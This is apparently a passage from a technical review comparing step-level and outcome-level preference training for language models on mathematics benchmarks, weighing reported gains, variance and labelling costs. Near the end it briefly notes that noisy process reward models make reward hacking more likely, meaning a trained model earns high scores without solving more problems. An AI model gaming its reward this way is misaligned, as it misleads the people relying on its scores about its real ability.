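These repeated runs also show how much results vary between training runs, which the other papers don't report. The standard errors of the four averages range from 0.06 to 0.09 points. With 20 runs each, this means single runs have a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points. If two identical methods were each trained once, their MATH scores would differ by more than about 0.8 to 1.1 points in one comparison out of twenty. Several of the step-level leads in the earlier tables are no larger than this. Liao and colleagues trained for one pass through the data at a low learning rate, so results may vary more with longer training or a higher learning rate.

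Two changes to ordinary DPO each had a larger effect than the step weights. Liao and colleagues gave it more pairs from the same lists, matching the best solution with each of the others, and its MATH score on Qwen2 rose from 54.26% to 55.02%. Their full method reached 55.46%, so the extra pairs closed 63% of the gap, and they closed the same share on DeepSeekMath. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.01 also raised ordinary DPO on Qwen2 to 55.30%, a gain of 1.04 points, nearly three times the effect of the step weights. The lower β improved the full method too, but a baseline left at one arbitrary β can make a finer unit look much better than it is.

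### Steps and whole solutions from one search

*CPL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest comparison of the two units using ordinary DPO. It had DeepSeekMath-Base-7B solve 5,000 training problems by tree search. Most steps are lines of a plan, such as which theorem to use or how to split up the problem, and the final step contains the full worked solution. As in Chen and colleagues' tree search, each partial plan gets a value. Steps with a positive value become chosen outputs, and alternatives at the same point with a negative value become rejected ones.

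Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on correct solutions from the search, then applied three kinds of preference training to data from that same search. One used DPO on complete responses and one used DPO on steps. The third used their own method, Step-APO, whose loss for a pair of steps is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta M - (V_w - V_l)\big)$$

Here V_w and V_l are the values that the search assigned after the chosen and the rejected step. In ordinary DPO every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. In Step-APO a pair starts with a higher weight, which falls to 0.5 only when βM equals the difference between the two values. A pair with a value gap of 0.7, typical for plan steps, starts at 0.67, and a pair with a gap of 0.1 starts at 0.52. Training therefore gives more weight to the steps that matter more to the outcome.

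| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 36.30 | 63.79 |
| DPO on whole responses | 37.72 | 69.29 |
| DPO on steps | 37.89 | 69.83 |
| Step-APO | 40.56 | 71.06 |

Changing the unit from whole responses to steps gained 0.17 points on MATH (about eight problems) and 0.54 on GSM8K (about seven). Both gains are well within the range that chance could produce. Adding the value gaps gained another 2.67 points on MATH, or about 133 problems, which is too many to attribute to chance. The extra gain on GSM8K was 1.23 points and is less certain.

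The two units may nearly tie partly because their datasets overlap more than usual. In these trees, the last step contains an entire solution, so some step-level pairs compare two complete solutions written from one plan. A plan step also rarely contains an arithmetic slip that training could single out. In Step-APO, the value gaps may help because they mark the important steps or simply because they make training push harder on every pair. Giving every pair the same fixed target would separate the two explanations.

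Wang and colleagues also varied where in the tree the pairs came from. Using every available pair of plan steps, instead of one per branching point, improved results on MATH and on two tests outside mathematics, but adding every pair of final solution steps made the model worse.

### Near-identical openings

In *Beyond Step Pruning* (AAAI 2026), Zhao, Min and colleagues object to whole-solution pairs for a different reason, which is that a model's sampled solutions to the same problem often begin alike. For example, when asked for the coefficient of x⁵⁰⁴ in (2 + x)⁵⁰⁵ − x⁵⁰⁵, Qwen2.5-7B began three sampled solutions by introducing the binomial expansion in slightly different words. Zhao and colleagues argue that such similar openings hinder DPO, which needs a large gap in likelihood between chosen and rejected solutions.

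The cancellation described earlier rules this out for openings that match word for word. Openings that say the same thing in different words do not fully cancel, so training favours one wording over another for no mathematical reason. This is the ordinary noise discussed earlier, and it should average out over many pairs.

Their second complaint is better founded. A model can supply both a right and a wrong solution only for problems it sometimes solves. Zhao and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem in Lai and colleagues' dataset and found that the model solved about 76% of the problems at least half the time, so pairs from such data offer little practice on hard problems.

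Their method, ISLA, therefore uses reference solutions to 10,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B failed in all eight attempts. At each point in a reference solution, the chosen output is the reference's next step, and the rejected output is whatever next step the model writes, with no check that it is wrong. ISLA then scores each pair by multiplying two quantities and keeps only the highest-scoring pairs. The first is the step's advantage, which is the rise in the model's success rate when it is given the reference step. The second is how unlikely the step's wording is under the probabilities the model assigns, with extreme values clipped because they often come from garbled text.

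The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen2.5, in percent.

| Training pairs | Share of chosen tokens | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solutions | 100% | 33.0 | 44.5 | 52.5 |
| Every step | 100% | 38.4 | 45.5 | 53.7 |
| Random steps | 12% (20% for 1.5B) | 37.7 | 42.6 | 52.0 |
| Steps with the highest advantage | 12% (20% for 1.5B) | 38.8 | 45.0 | 54.2 |
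| Steps that ISLA selects | 12% (20% for 1.5B) | 39.2 | 46.1 | 55.0 |

On the two larger models, training on every step instead of whole solutions raised scores by 1.0 and 1.2 points. Training on selected steps instead of random ones, with the same amount of text, raised them by 3.5 and 3.0 points, and random steps did worse than whole solutions. The smallest model gained more from switching to steps (5.4 points) than from selecting them (1.5 points). It scored 3.2% before training, so much of what it learned was probably how to produce an answer in the expected form.

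The results differ widely between tests, which the averages don't show. On the 500-problem MATH subset, ISLA beat whole-solution pairs by one point, or five problems, with the 7-billion-parameter model. Choosing steps by advantage alone did better than ISLA there. ISLA's biggest lead over whole solutions, 6.3 points, was on a small test of undergraduate problems.

The experiment does not test the claim about openings. In the whole-solution baseline, the chosen output is the reference solution and the rejected output is the model's own wrong attempt, so the two rarely start alike. A test would need pairs in which the model generated both outputs, sorted by how similar their openings are. The closest existing evidence is against the claim. Lu and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues each gained about 2 points on MATH by giving both outputs in a pair the same opening.

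### Restarting from the critical step

*GPO* builds each pair by continuing a solution from a single critical step in two ways, one ending in a right final answer and the other in a wrong one. To find that step, it splits the solution at line breaks, merges short lines into longer steps, and picks the step with the highest estimated advantage.

The baseline is ordinary DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions that the same model wrote separately. It uses the same filtered set of problems and the same settings. The starting model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, is stronger than those in the 2024 experiments.

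| Test | Problems | Start | DPO on whole solutions | DPO from critical steps | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH subset | 500 | 71.6 | 82.4 | 86.8 | 22 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 88.5 | about 32 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 2 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 2 |

The rise from 20.0% to 26.7% on each year's AIME is two problems, from six to eight. Even if the two models agreed on all the other problems, the favoured model would be the one to solve both extra problems by chance one time in four. The leads on the MATH subset and GSM8K are more reliable, and would remain significant if the models disagreed on up to 25% and 20% of the problems, respectively.

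*GPO* describes every score as the average of three training runs. But all 20 AIME scores of the trained models correspond to a whole number of problems out of 30, and all ten MATH scores to a whole number out of 500. Any one average of three runs would do that only about a third of the time, so these scores may come from single runs. If so, a lucky run could have raised any of them.

The most informative control replaced the critical step with a random one. It used PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains on new solutions from the model instead of fixed pairs. On the MATH subset, ordinary PPO scored 79.6%, restarting from a random step scored 79.9%, and restarting from the critical step scored 87.9%. In this experiment, restarting partway through a solution made almost no difference unless it began at the critical step. The 8-point gain is much larger than GPO's gains of 1.8 to 3.0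 points with three preference objectives on the same test, so its exact size may not be reliable.

A critical step in this sense is one from which the solution can go right or wrong, whether or not the step contains an error. One of the paper's examples, from a general reasoning test, gives September 1, 2021 as the date a week ago and asks for the date 24 hours later. In its second step the model works out that today is September 8, but it then drops that fact and answers September 2. GPO marks this step as critical because some completions from there reach the right answer, September 9. When 50 students chose the most critical of the solution's four steps, 44% picked GPO's and 32% picked the next one. Across five such problems, agreement with GPO ranged from 44% to 88%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

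The size of the step seems to matter less. For a reasoning test with solutions of about 190 lines, *GPO* grouped every 15 lines into one step. Accuracy on the 200 questions was 36.0%, compared with 29.0% for ordinary DPO. The test does not cover mathematics, and no run used finer steps for comparison, but 15-line steps were evidently fine enough to be useful.

### Single tokens

The finest possible unit is one token, and two methods from 2024 use it in different ways. Lin and colleagues, in *Critical Tokens Matter*, look for the token in a wrong solution after which sampled completions almost never recover. Sampling from every token takes a lot of compute, so they train one copy of the model on right solutions and another on wrong ones, and compare the probabilities the two copies assign to each token. They treat tokens with a much higher probability under the second copy as likely critical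 tokens. Their method, cDPO, uses these scores to weight the tokens of the rejected solution. They reported gains on GSM8K and on a subset of MATH. But cDPO changes both the unit and the way of finding the mistake, so its gains over ordinary DPO do not establish that tokens are a better unit than steps.

Zeng and colleagues' *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, or TDPO, still compares whole responses and does not locate mistakes within them. It adds a penalty at each token for moving the model's next-token probabilities away from those of the reference model, which makes training more conservative. Zeng and colleagues tested it on dialogue and film reviews, not mathematics. The informal replication described earlier applied it to mathematics, but without a comparable score for DPO.

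Tokens may also be an unnatural unit for mathematical mistakes. Liao and colleagues give an example with three solutions to a problem about complex numbers. The first two multiply before adding but are worded quite differently. The third copies the first almost token for token but adds before multiplying. A score summed over tokens rates the first solution as closer to the third than to the second, although the first two share the same reasoning. A single wrong token can also be an early sign of a misunderstanding that is spread over the next sentence.

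The same example shows why the labels need to be correct. Liao and colleagues describe the first two solutions as following the correct steps, but both give (5 + 3i)(5 − 3i) as 16 when it is 34, and all three final answers are wrong. Training a model to prefer the first solution's arithmetic would reinforce the error whether the unit was a whole solution, a step or a token.

### Size against place

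The table compares the controlled results. The first three rows are from experiments that change the size of the unit, and the last three are from experiments that change which steps training emphasises.

| Source | Change | Test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whole responses to steps | MATH | 0.2 |
| Liao and colleagues | Step weights added | MATH | 0.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Whole solutions to every step, 7B | Average of six tests | 1.2 |
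| Wang and colleagues | Value gaps added to step pairs | MATH | 2.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Random steps to selected steps, 7B | Average of six tests | 3.0 |
| *GPO* | Random restarts to critical steps, with PPO | MATH subset | 8.0 |

A finer unit does not consistently improve results by a useful amount. Choosing which parts of a solution to train on has so far mattered more, at least for models of about 7 billion parameters. The comparison is uneven, though, because in the last three rows the researchers were testing the main idea of their own method, while in the first and third rows the step-level run was a baseline that their method had to beat.

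Two earlier results also limit the claim that the location of the error matters. Lu and colleagues cut solutions at random steps and still gained about 2 points on one model, and Hwang and colleagues moved the labelled first error by more than a step without changing accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the location only needs to be roughly right. In Lu and colleagues' pairs, the rejected continuation always ends in a wrong answer, so the text that training contrasts includes the mistake wherever the cut is. Hwang and colleagues compared several reasonable guesses about the error's location with one another, never with a random step. If so, the contrasted text needs to include the mistake, but finding the exact step or token will help little.

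## Whether the gain shrinks for stronger models

Most of the comparisons so far used models of about 7 billion parameters. Step-level training could improve strong models less than weak ones, but that wouldn't show that its lead over outcome-level pairs is smaller for them. A strong model might gain little from any preference training and still gain twice as much from step-level pairs as from outcome-level ones. Measuring the lead requires an outcome-level control for every model, and few researchers have trained such controls at more than one model size.

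### Gains by size and by starting score

Lai and colleagues applied step-level training to eight starting models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. A one-point gain removes a larger share of the errors when the starting model makes fewer of them, so the table also divides each gain by the percentage of problems the starting model got wrong. For example, Qwen2-7B missed 45.2% of MATH problems and gained 1.0 point, so its errors fell by 2.2%.

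| Starting model | Parameters (billions) | MATH, start | MATH, gain | Share of MATH errors removed | GSM8K, gain | Share of GSM8K errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-RL | 7 | 51.7 | 1.5 | 3.1% | 0.5 | 4% |
| DeepSeekMath, fine-tuned | 7 | 52.9 | 1.2 | 2.5% | 0.0 | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 7 | 54.8 | 1.0 | 2.2% | 0.3 | 3% |
| Qwen1.5-32B, fine-tuned | 32 | 54.9 | 2.0 | 4.4% | 0.9 | 9% |
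| Qwen2-57B, fine-tuned | 57 | 54.6 | 1.9 | 4.2% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 70 | 56.9 | 2.6 | 6.0% | 1.1 | 14% |
| Qwen2-72B, fine-tuned | 72 | 61.7 | 3.0 | 7.8% | 1.0 | 14% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 72 | 69.4 | 1.4 | 4.6% | 1.6 | 21% |

On MATH, larger models tend to gain more, but models with higher starting scores tend to gain less. Three of the Qwen models start within 0.3 points of each other, and the two larger ones gain about twice as much as the 7-billion-parameter one. Of the two 72-billion-parameter models, the one that starts higher gains less than half as much as the other. It also removes a smaller share of its errors, so its smaller gain is not just due to having fewer errors to fix. That share, 4.6%, is still larger than for any of the 7-billion-parameter models.

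GSM8K shows no such drop. Qwen2-72B-Instruct removed 21 of its roughly 100 errors there, the largest share in the table.

Unlike the other 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct is Alibaba's own finished version and had already been through preference training. Earlier training of this kind does not necessarily use up the benefit, since DeepSeekMath-RL had been through reinforcement learning and still gained the most of the three small models. The starting score also depends heavily on the prompt. Lai and colleagues list Qwen2-72B-Instruct at 59.7% on MATH, and at 69.4% with their own prompt. That 9.7-point difference is more than three times the largest gain in the table.

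The small models also trained for eight passes through the pairs, or about 625 updates, and the larger models for only four. The larger models therefore gained more from half as many updates.

### Testing the "untapped potential" explanation

Lai and colleagues suggest that larger models have untapped potential. If fine-tuning has left a model below its best possible performance, step-level training can bring it closer. This argument is circular if the gain itself is the only evidence of potential. Testing it requires a separate measure of how much the model could have improved, such as how well the same base model does with a different training recipe.

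By that measure, the 72-billion-parameter model had plenty of room to improve. Alibaba's version scored 7.7 points higher than the one Lai and colleagues fine-tuned, which then made the largest gain in the table. DeepSeekMath gained only 1.2 points, and it showed no sign of room to improve, since its developer's reinforcement-learning version scored below the fine-tuned one. Lai and colleagues also fine-tuned the small models for three passes over the data and the larger ones for two, which could have left the larger ones further from their ceilings. All of this fits the explanation, but the evidence is only two base models and a difference in training settings.

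A cleaner test is to vary model size within one family, as *Thinking Preference Optimization* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) did with pairs of whole solutions. In each pair, the chosen solution is a long one by DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and the rejected solution is a short one by a smaller model. In about 8,000 of the 10,000 pairs, both solutions reach the same answer, so the pairs carry almost no information about where mistakes occur.

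Preference training unrelated to steps raised the MATH500 scores of Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 1.0, 1.6 and 2.4 points. These gains equal 2%, 6% and 14% of the models' errors. Because larger models can gain more without step-level training, a step-specific explanation of the pattern in Lai and colleagues' results is less convincing. However, the gains are only 5, 8 and 12 problems, and on a set of Olympiad problems they were about the same for all three models, at 2.0, 1.9 and 2.2 points.

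In the same experiments, a model's starting score predicted little about how much its score changed. Three other 7-billion-parameter models, all already fine-tuned on long solutions, started at 82.8%, 84.0% and 87.4% on MATH500 and changed by +0.6, −1.2 and +3.8 points, so the strongest of the three gained the most.

### The lead over outcome-level pairs

Lai and colleagues trained outcome-level controls at only two model sizes, 7 and 72 billion parameters. The step-level lead on MATH grew from 0.8 points for the smaller model to 1.6 for the larger. As a share of the errors left after outcome-level training, it grew from 1.8% to 4.3%.

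This is weak evidence of a trend. If the two models in each comparison disagree on 10% of MATH, each lead has a standard error of about 0.45 points and the difference between the leads has a standard error of about 0.6, so growth of 0.8 points could easily be chance. Outcome-level pairs also helped the large model more, by 0.8 points instead of 0.2, which again suggests that large models benefit more from preference training in general.

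Xu and colleagues found that Full-Step-DPO added 2.3 and 2.4 points on MATH to their two weaker models and 1.5 to each of the two stronger ones. But the weaker models had more errors to remove, and the shares removed were almost identical, at 3.2%, 3.6%, 3.1% and 3.3%. On GSM8K the shares did fall, from 17% and 16% for the weaker models to 11% and 9% for the stronger ones. All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so these results reflect differences in starting score rather than size and don't contradict the size pattern. They also can't show how the lead over outcome-level pairs changes with model strength, because outcome-level training damaged three of the four models.

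A result from Xu and colleagues may explain why the gain shrinks for stronger models, where it does. They sampled several solutions to each GSM8K problem and chose an answer either by majority vote or by taking the solution their process reward model scored highest. The reward model often beat the majority vote on the two weaker models but did worse than the vote on the two stronger ones. They had built the reward model from their fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, so the stronger models' solutions were about as good as that model's own. Step labels from a source no better than the model being trained probably help it less, and the labels have to improve along with the model.

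### When a model can repair its own mistakes

Newer models complicate the argument for step-level pairs in a different way. DeepSeek-R1 and similar systems write thousands of tokens before answering, trying approaches, checking results and sometimes going back. Step-DPO penalises the first error in a wrong solution, which makes sense if a solution can't recover from a mistake. But in a long solution, the model may have fixed the first error a few lines later, and the answer may be wrong for another reason.

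*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested existing process reward models on two sets of solutions with correct final answers. One set was free of errors, and in the other the model that wrote the solutions had made mistakes and then corrected them. The reward models had to judge whether the solutions were correct.

| Process reward model | Error-free solutions | Solutions with repaired errors |
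|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

They address this with two labelling rules. A step that builds on an earlier error is wrong, and a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach is right. A language model reads the solution and applies the rules. The prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) is stricter about the mistake itself and requires the labelling model to mark a step incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right.

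Both approaches have to examine the working because rollouts reveal much less about whether a step is correct once a model can fix its own mistakes. In the earlier example, a model succeeded 90% of the time after the right sum, 48 + 24 = 72, and never after the wrong one. Suppose a better model notices and fixes the wrong sum 80% of the time. Its chance of success after the mistake is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and the gap between the two steps falls from 90 points to 18. Four or eight rollouts would often fail to detect a gap that small.

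The small gap may be justified, since the error barely lowers the final score. But the choice between correctness labels and value labels then matters more, because value labels hardly penalize mistakes that the model usually corrects.

#### How often models actually correct themselves

The problem may be smaller than it looks. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematical problems. They used a language model to find each candidate answer in a solution, then checked what happened afterwards. Over 90% of the later reasoning confirmed the answer already given, whether right or wrong. In most cases, less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The reasoning after the first answer used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

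That 2% is a share of all re-examinations, most of which start from a right answer, so it isn't the rate at which models correct wrong ones. If a model's first answer is right 70% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points means it corrected about 12% of its wrong first answers, net of any right answers it changed to wrong ones. The count also starts at the first candidate answer, so it misses mistakes the model fixed before reaching that answer. On harder problems the first answer comes later, which leaves more room for such corrections.

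Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off after the first, second and later candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text constant. Models trained on solutions with six candidate answers were about 4 points more accurate than models trained on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for 0.3. This suggests that avoiding mistakes on the way to the first answer still matters more than learning to recover from them, which favours step-level training.

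### A matched test on long solutions

In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) tested step-level and outcome-level pairs on models of this kind. They fine-tuned three models on about 80,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then trained separate copies with outcome-level DPO, Step-DPO and GRPO on the same set of problems. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of solutions to each problem, rewards each one for its final answer alone, and makes the model more likely to write those that did better than the group's average.

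| Starting model | MATH500, outcome-level DPO | MATH500, Step-DPO | MATH500, GRPO | AIME 2024, outcome-level DPO | AIME 2024, Step-DPO | AIME 2024, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 32.4 | 42.6 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.5 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.4 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 |

On MATH500, step-level pairs led outcome-level pairs by 8.3, 4.9 and 1.1 points, with the lead shrinking as the outcome-level score rose. On AIME, the lead changed little, at 10.2, 12.0 and 12.5 points. The simplest explanation is that few MATH500 problems were still hard for the strongest of the three models, and that the lead persists wherever a model still makes many mistakes. However, each AIME lead amounts to only three or four problems, and all three models were tested on the same 30.

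Most of these leads are larger than the 1 or 2 points typical of the 2024 experiments. That is what one would expect from the variance argument, since the mistake takes up a smaller fraction of a solution that is thousands of tokens long.

Xiong and colleagues label steps by value, not by looking for the first error. They estimate the chance of success after each of two candidate steps, using eight rollouts, and keep the pair only if

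$$\log \hat g(\text{chosen}) - \log \hat g(\text{rejected}) > 0.4$$

where ĝ is the estimated chance. The ratio of the two chances must therefore be at least 1.49. The self-correcting model in the example above has a ratio of 0.9/0.72, or 1.25, so this filter would throw the pair out. It would keep the pair only if the mistake cut the chance of success to about 60% or less. The experiment therefore supports penalising mistakes that the model can't usually repair, and it leaves open whether first-error labels would do as well.

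The filter is less strict on hard problems. Suppose two steps each lead to success 10% of the time. If we simply count successes in eight rollouts from each step, exactly one step will have none about half the time, and the pair will pass with an arbitrary label. Xiong and colleagues reweight their rollouts, which may reduce this problem. For MATH500 they also ran the rollouts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model to save time, so the labels for the larger models reflect which steps a much smaller model could recover from. Yang, He and colleagues found that two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters gave the same rollout label to only 79% of steps and agreed less on longer solutions.

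The outcome-level control, which is better documented than most, used the same pool of problems, four new solutions to each problem and four rounds of fresh data. The two methods probably still produced different numbers of pairs. The step-level procedure examined four points in each solution, so one problem could yield several pairs. An outcome-level pair needs both a right and a wrong solution. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, all four attempts succeed in 66% of cases and yield no pair. Outcome-level pairs therefore become scarcer as a model improves, unless the problems get harder too.

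### Outcome labels without pairs

Like outcome-level DPO, GRPO learns only from final answers, but it scored between 2.3 and 12.4 points higher on MATH500. Step-DPO's lead over outcome-level DPO therefore can't be explained simply by final answers containing too little information. GRPO also beat Step-DPO on MATH500, by 0.7 to 4.1 points, and the two were close on AIME. Averaged over those tests and two others, in science and logic, GRPO and Step-DPO scored within a point of each other on all three models.

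For models that reason at length, reinforcement learning on final answers is a stronger alternative to step-level pairs than outcome-level pairs are. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) argued for this approach. According to Xiong and colleagues, its developers started from a base model, skipped fine-tuning on worked solutions, and rewarded answers with a rule-based check. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce it, still lists step-aware rewards and preference optimization as promising directions. It includes preference optimization because the reinforcement learning needs so much computation.

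Whether final answers are enough to train on seems to depend on the starting model. Xiong and colleagues cite published results for SimpleRL, which applies outcome-only reinforcement learning directly to a base model. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 52.0% to 80.2%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 13.6% to 23.0%. If a model rarely reaches a right answer, this kind of training has almost nothing to reward. After fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the same Llama model reached 86.5% with GRPO. The recipes used different data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that stronger starting models need step labels less.

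Step-level signals can also do harm in reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that process reward models are often better than outcome-based ones for choosing among finished solutions, but that the advantage is less clear during online training. Outcome rewards can work better there, and a noisy process reward model makes reward hacking more likely, in which the model being trained learns to earn high scores without solving more problems. Preference pairs are less exposed to this because their labels are fixed before each round of training.

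Xiong and colleagues' full method adds a small planning module that states the aim of each step before the model writes it. It beat GRPO by 4.0 to 5.0 points on MATH500. When they trained the Llama version on outcome-level pairs instead of step-level pairs, its score fell from 91.5% to 78.2%. GRPO had no planning module, so the experiment can't show whether step-level pairs would still beat GRPO if GRPO had one too.

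## Data efficiency and the cost of making step-level pairs

Lai and colleagues call Step-DPO data-efficient, claiming that 10,000 step-level pairs and fewer than 500 training updates can raise accuracy on MATH by nearly 3 points in models with over 70 billion parameters. The gains listed earlier support this for two of the three largest models, which trained for about 310 updates. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less and took more than 500 updates.

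All of these gains are measured against the starting model, so they don't show how step-level pairs compare with outcome-level pairs. Lai and colleagues compared the two only in their smaller experiment, with 5,000 pairs of each kind. There, step-level pairs improved the model more, but they also took more work to make.

### What it takes to make 10,000 pairs

Lai and colleagues used 299,000 of their 374,000 worked solutions with correct final answers for fine-tuning. The problems for the preference stage came from the remaining 75,000 or so, plus part of AQuA, a dataset of algebra word problems. Problems that the model solves on the first attempt produce no pair. If the model attempted each of the remaining problems once, it generated at least seven solutions for every pair that was kept, not counting the continuations that supply the correct steps.

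Lai and colleagues describe the procedure as economical because the person or GPT-4 reading the working only has to locate errors and rank answers, not write solutions. That makes it cheaper than hiring people to write corrections, but outcome-level pairs don't require a person or GPT-4 to read the working.

### Eight times more efficient than what?

Setlur and colleagues report a much larger efficiency gain, but they compare step-level training with supervised fine-tuning, not with outcome-level pairs. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write and solve problems resembling those in GSM8K and MATH, then fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama-2-7B on datasets of increasing size. Adding step-level training matched the accuracy of fine-tuning alone on eight times as many synthetic problems.

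Part of that gain came without preference pairs. Setlur and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned model, kept up to four varied correct ones, and fine-tuned on those. This alone had the same effect as doubling the number of synthetic problems, so the step-level pairs account for the remaining factor of four.

The multiple also sounds larger than the gain in accuracy. When Setlur and colleagues fitted a curve to the fine-tuning results, the error rate fell roughly as

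$$\text{error} \propto D^{-0.15}\ \text{(GSM8K)}, \qquad \text{error} \propto D^{-0.05}\ \text{(MATH)}$$

where D is the number of synthetic problems. Eight times the data therefore multiplies the error rate by 8^(−0.15), about 0.73, on GSM8K and by 8^(−0.05), about 0.90, on MATH. A model that missed 20% of GSM8K and 50% of MATH would gain about 5 points on each. On a curve this flat, even a moderate improvement equals a huge increase in data.

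The method reduces the amount of text needed from GPT-4 and Gemini. Setlur and colleagues spent about 3,000 dollars of OpenAI credits on the synthetic data. They estimate that replicating all their experiments takes about 1,000 hours on machines with eight H100 GPUs, which is 8,000 GPU-hours if the estimate refers to whole machines. In that case, at one dollar per GPU-hour, the computation would cost more than twice as much as the credits. They do not say how much of the computation went to step labels, but the labelling was substantial, because for each problem they sampled five completions from every step of eight wrong solutions.

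Setlur and colleagues included ordinary outcome-level DPO as a control, but it failed to improve on the fine-tuned model, even after they tuned β. Taken at face value, this result means that step-level pairs beat outcome-level pairs by at least as much as they beat fine-tuning alone. However, outcome-level training did improve the starting models of Lu and colleagues and of Yi and colleagues, so this control may understate what outcome-level pairs can do.

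### What each method costs

The methods differ enormously in how much text the model has to write to label one problem. The table assumes solutions of eight steps.

| Source | What the model writes for one problem | How the step is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-level pairs from 32 samples | 32 whole solutions | No step needed |
| Lai and colleagues | One or more solutions, then several continuations of each wrong one | GPT-4 or a person reads the working |
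| Lu and colleagues | Continuations of a right solution, at raised temperature, until one ends wrong | At random |
| Hwang and colleagues | Up to 32 completions for each wrong solution | First step from which all four completions fail |
| Setlur and colleagues | Up to 320 completions for eight wrong solutions | First step with the lowest estimated chance of success |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 3,000 candidate steps | Values from tree search |

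Lu and colleagues' method takes the least compute because it creates an error instead of looking for one. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly describes the method as generating wrong examples at steps chosen in advance. If a continuation ends in a wrong answer with probability q, the model needs 1/q attempts on average to produce one, which is two attempts for a model that fails half the time and about eight for one that fails 12% of the time. Raising the temperature makes failures more common, so the model needs fewer attempts.

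Chen and colleagues built at most ten trees per question, with up to 60 rounds of search per tree and five candidate steps each time the search expanded a node. They stopped early once a question had four complete correct solutions. They collected 56,000 correct solutions to 15,000 questions, an average of 3.7 per question, so most questions probably needed far fewer than ten trees. Tree search has an advantage over Lai and colleagues' method because it needs neither GPT-4 nor a human reader.

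Liu and colleagues describe two other ways to reduce the number of rollouts. In some tree searches, the model rates its own steps, and some researchers have another language model judge each step of a long solution. Both methods replace many completions with a single evaluation, but the accuracy of the labels then depends on the model doing the judging.

### Rollouts for every step

Rollouts take the most compute when researchers label every step of every solution, usually to train a process reward model. Suppose the model writes 32 solutions to a problem, each with eight steps. Outcome labels require only those solutions, while eight rollouts from every step require another 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 completions. Xu and colleagues express this compute as O(MNK), for M solutions, N rollouts and K steps, compared with O(M) for outcome labels.

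Counting completions overstates the difference, because a rollout from a late step has little left to write. A completion that starts after step i contains 8 − i steps, or 3.5 on average. The 2,048 completions therefore contain 7,168 steps, compared with 256 in the original solutions, which is 28 times as much text. In general the ratio is

$$\frac{\text{text in rollouts}}{\text{text in solutions}} = \frac{N(K-1)}{2}$$

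Running eight rollouts from each step of a 100-step solution would produce 396 times as much text as the solution. Labelling every step is therefore impractical for models that reason at length, which is probably one reason Xiong and colleagues examined only four points in each solution.

Searching for the first error takes far fewer completions than labelling every step of every solution. The search can skip correct solutions, start at the first step, and stop when it finds the error. In the Mistral-7B experiment by Hwang and colleagues, the first error on MATH was at step 1.86 on average. With four completions per step, a search that stopped there would need about seven completions for each wrong solution.

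*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* still uses eight rollouts per step in its Step-DPO baseline. If each of its 450 training problems had one eight-step chain, labelling every step directly would take 28,800 completions, though a process reward model can spread that computation over later solutions.

### A reward model trained without rollouts

Xu and colleagues tested whether the rollouts are worth the compute. A finished solution counts as one rollout from each of its steps, because the model continued from each one to the end. Their shortcut of labelling every step with the solution's final result is therefore equivalent to using one rollout per step (N = 1).

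Such labels are right on average but very noisy. If a step leads to the right answer 60% of the time, a single result has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49, around the true value. Averaging eight rollouts reduces that to 0.17. But the reward model trains on many solutions, so the noise can average out across similar steps. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that a large and varied set of solutions makes the reward model more tolerant of imprecise labels.

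With M fixed at 32, a separate reward model was trained on the labels from each value of N. Each reward model was then used to pick the best of 15 solutions that a 7-billion-parameter model had written to each test problem. With N = 1, accuracy was 85.3% on GSM8K and 34.2% on MATH, and producing the training data took 8.5 hours on one A100 GPU. Larger values of N changed accuracy by no more than about 1%.

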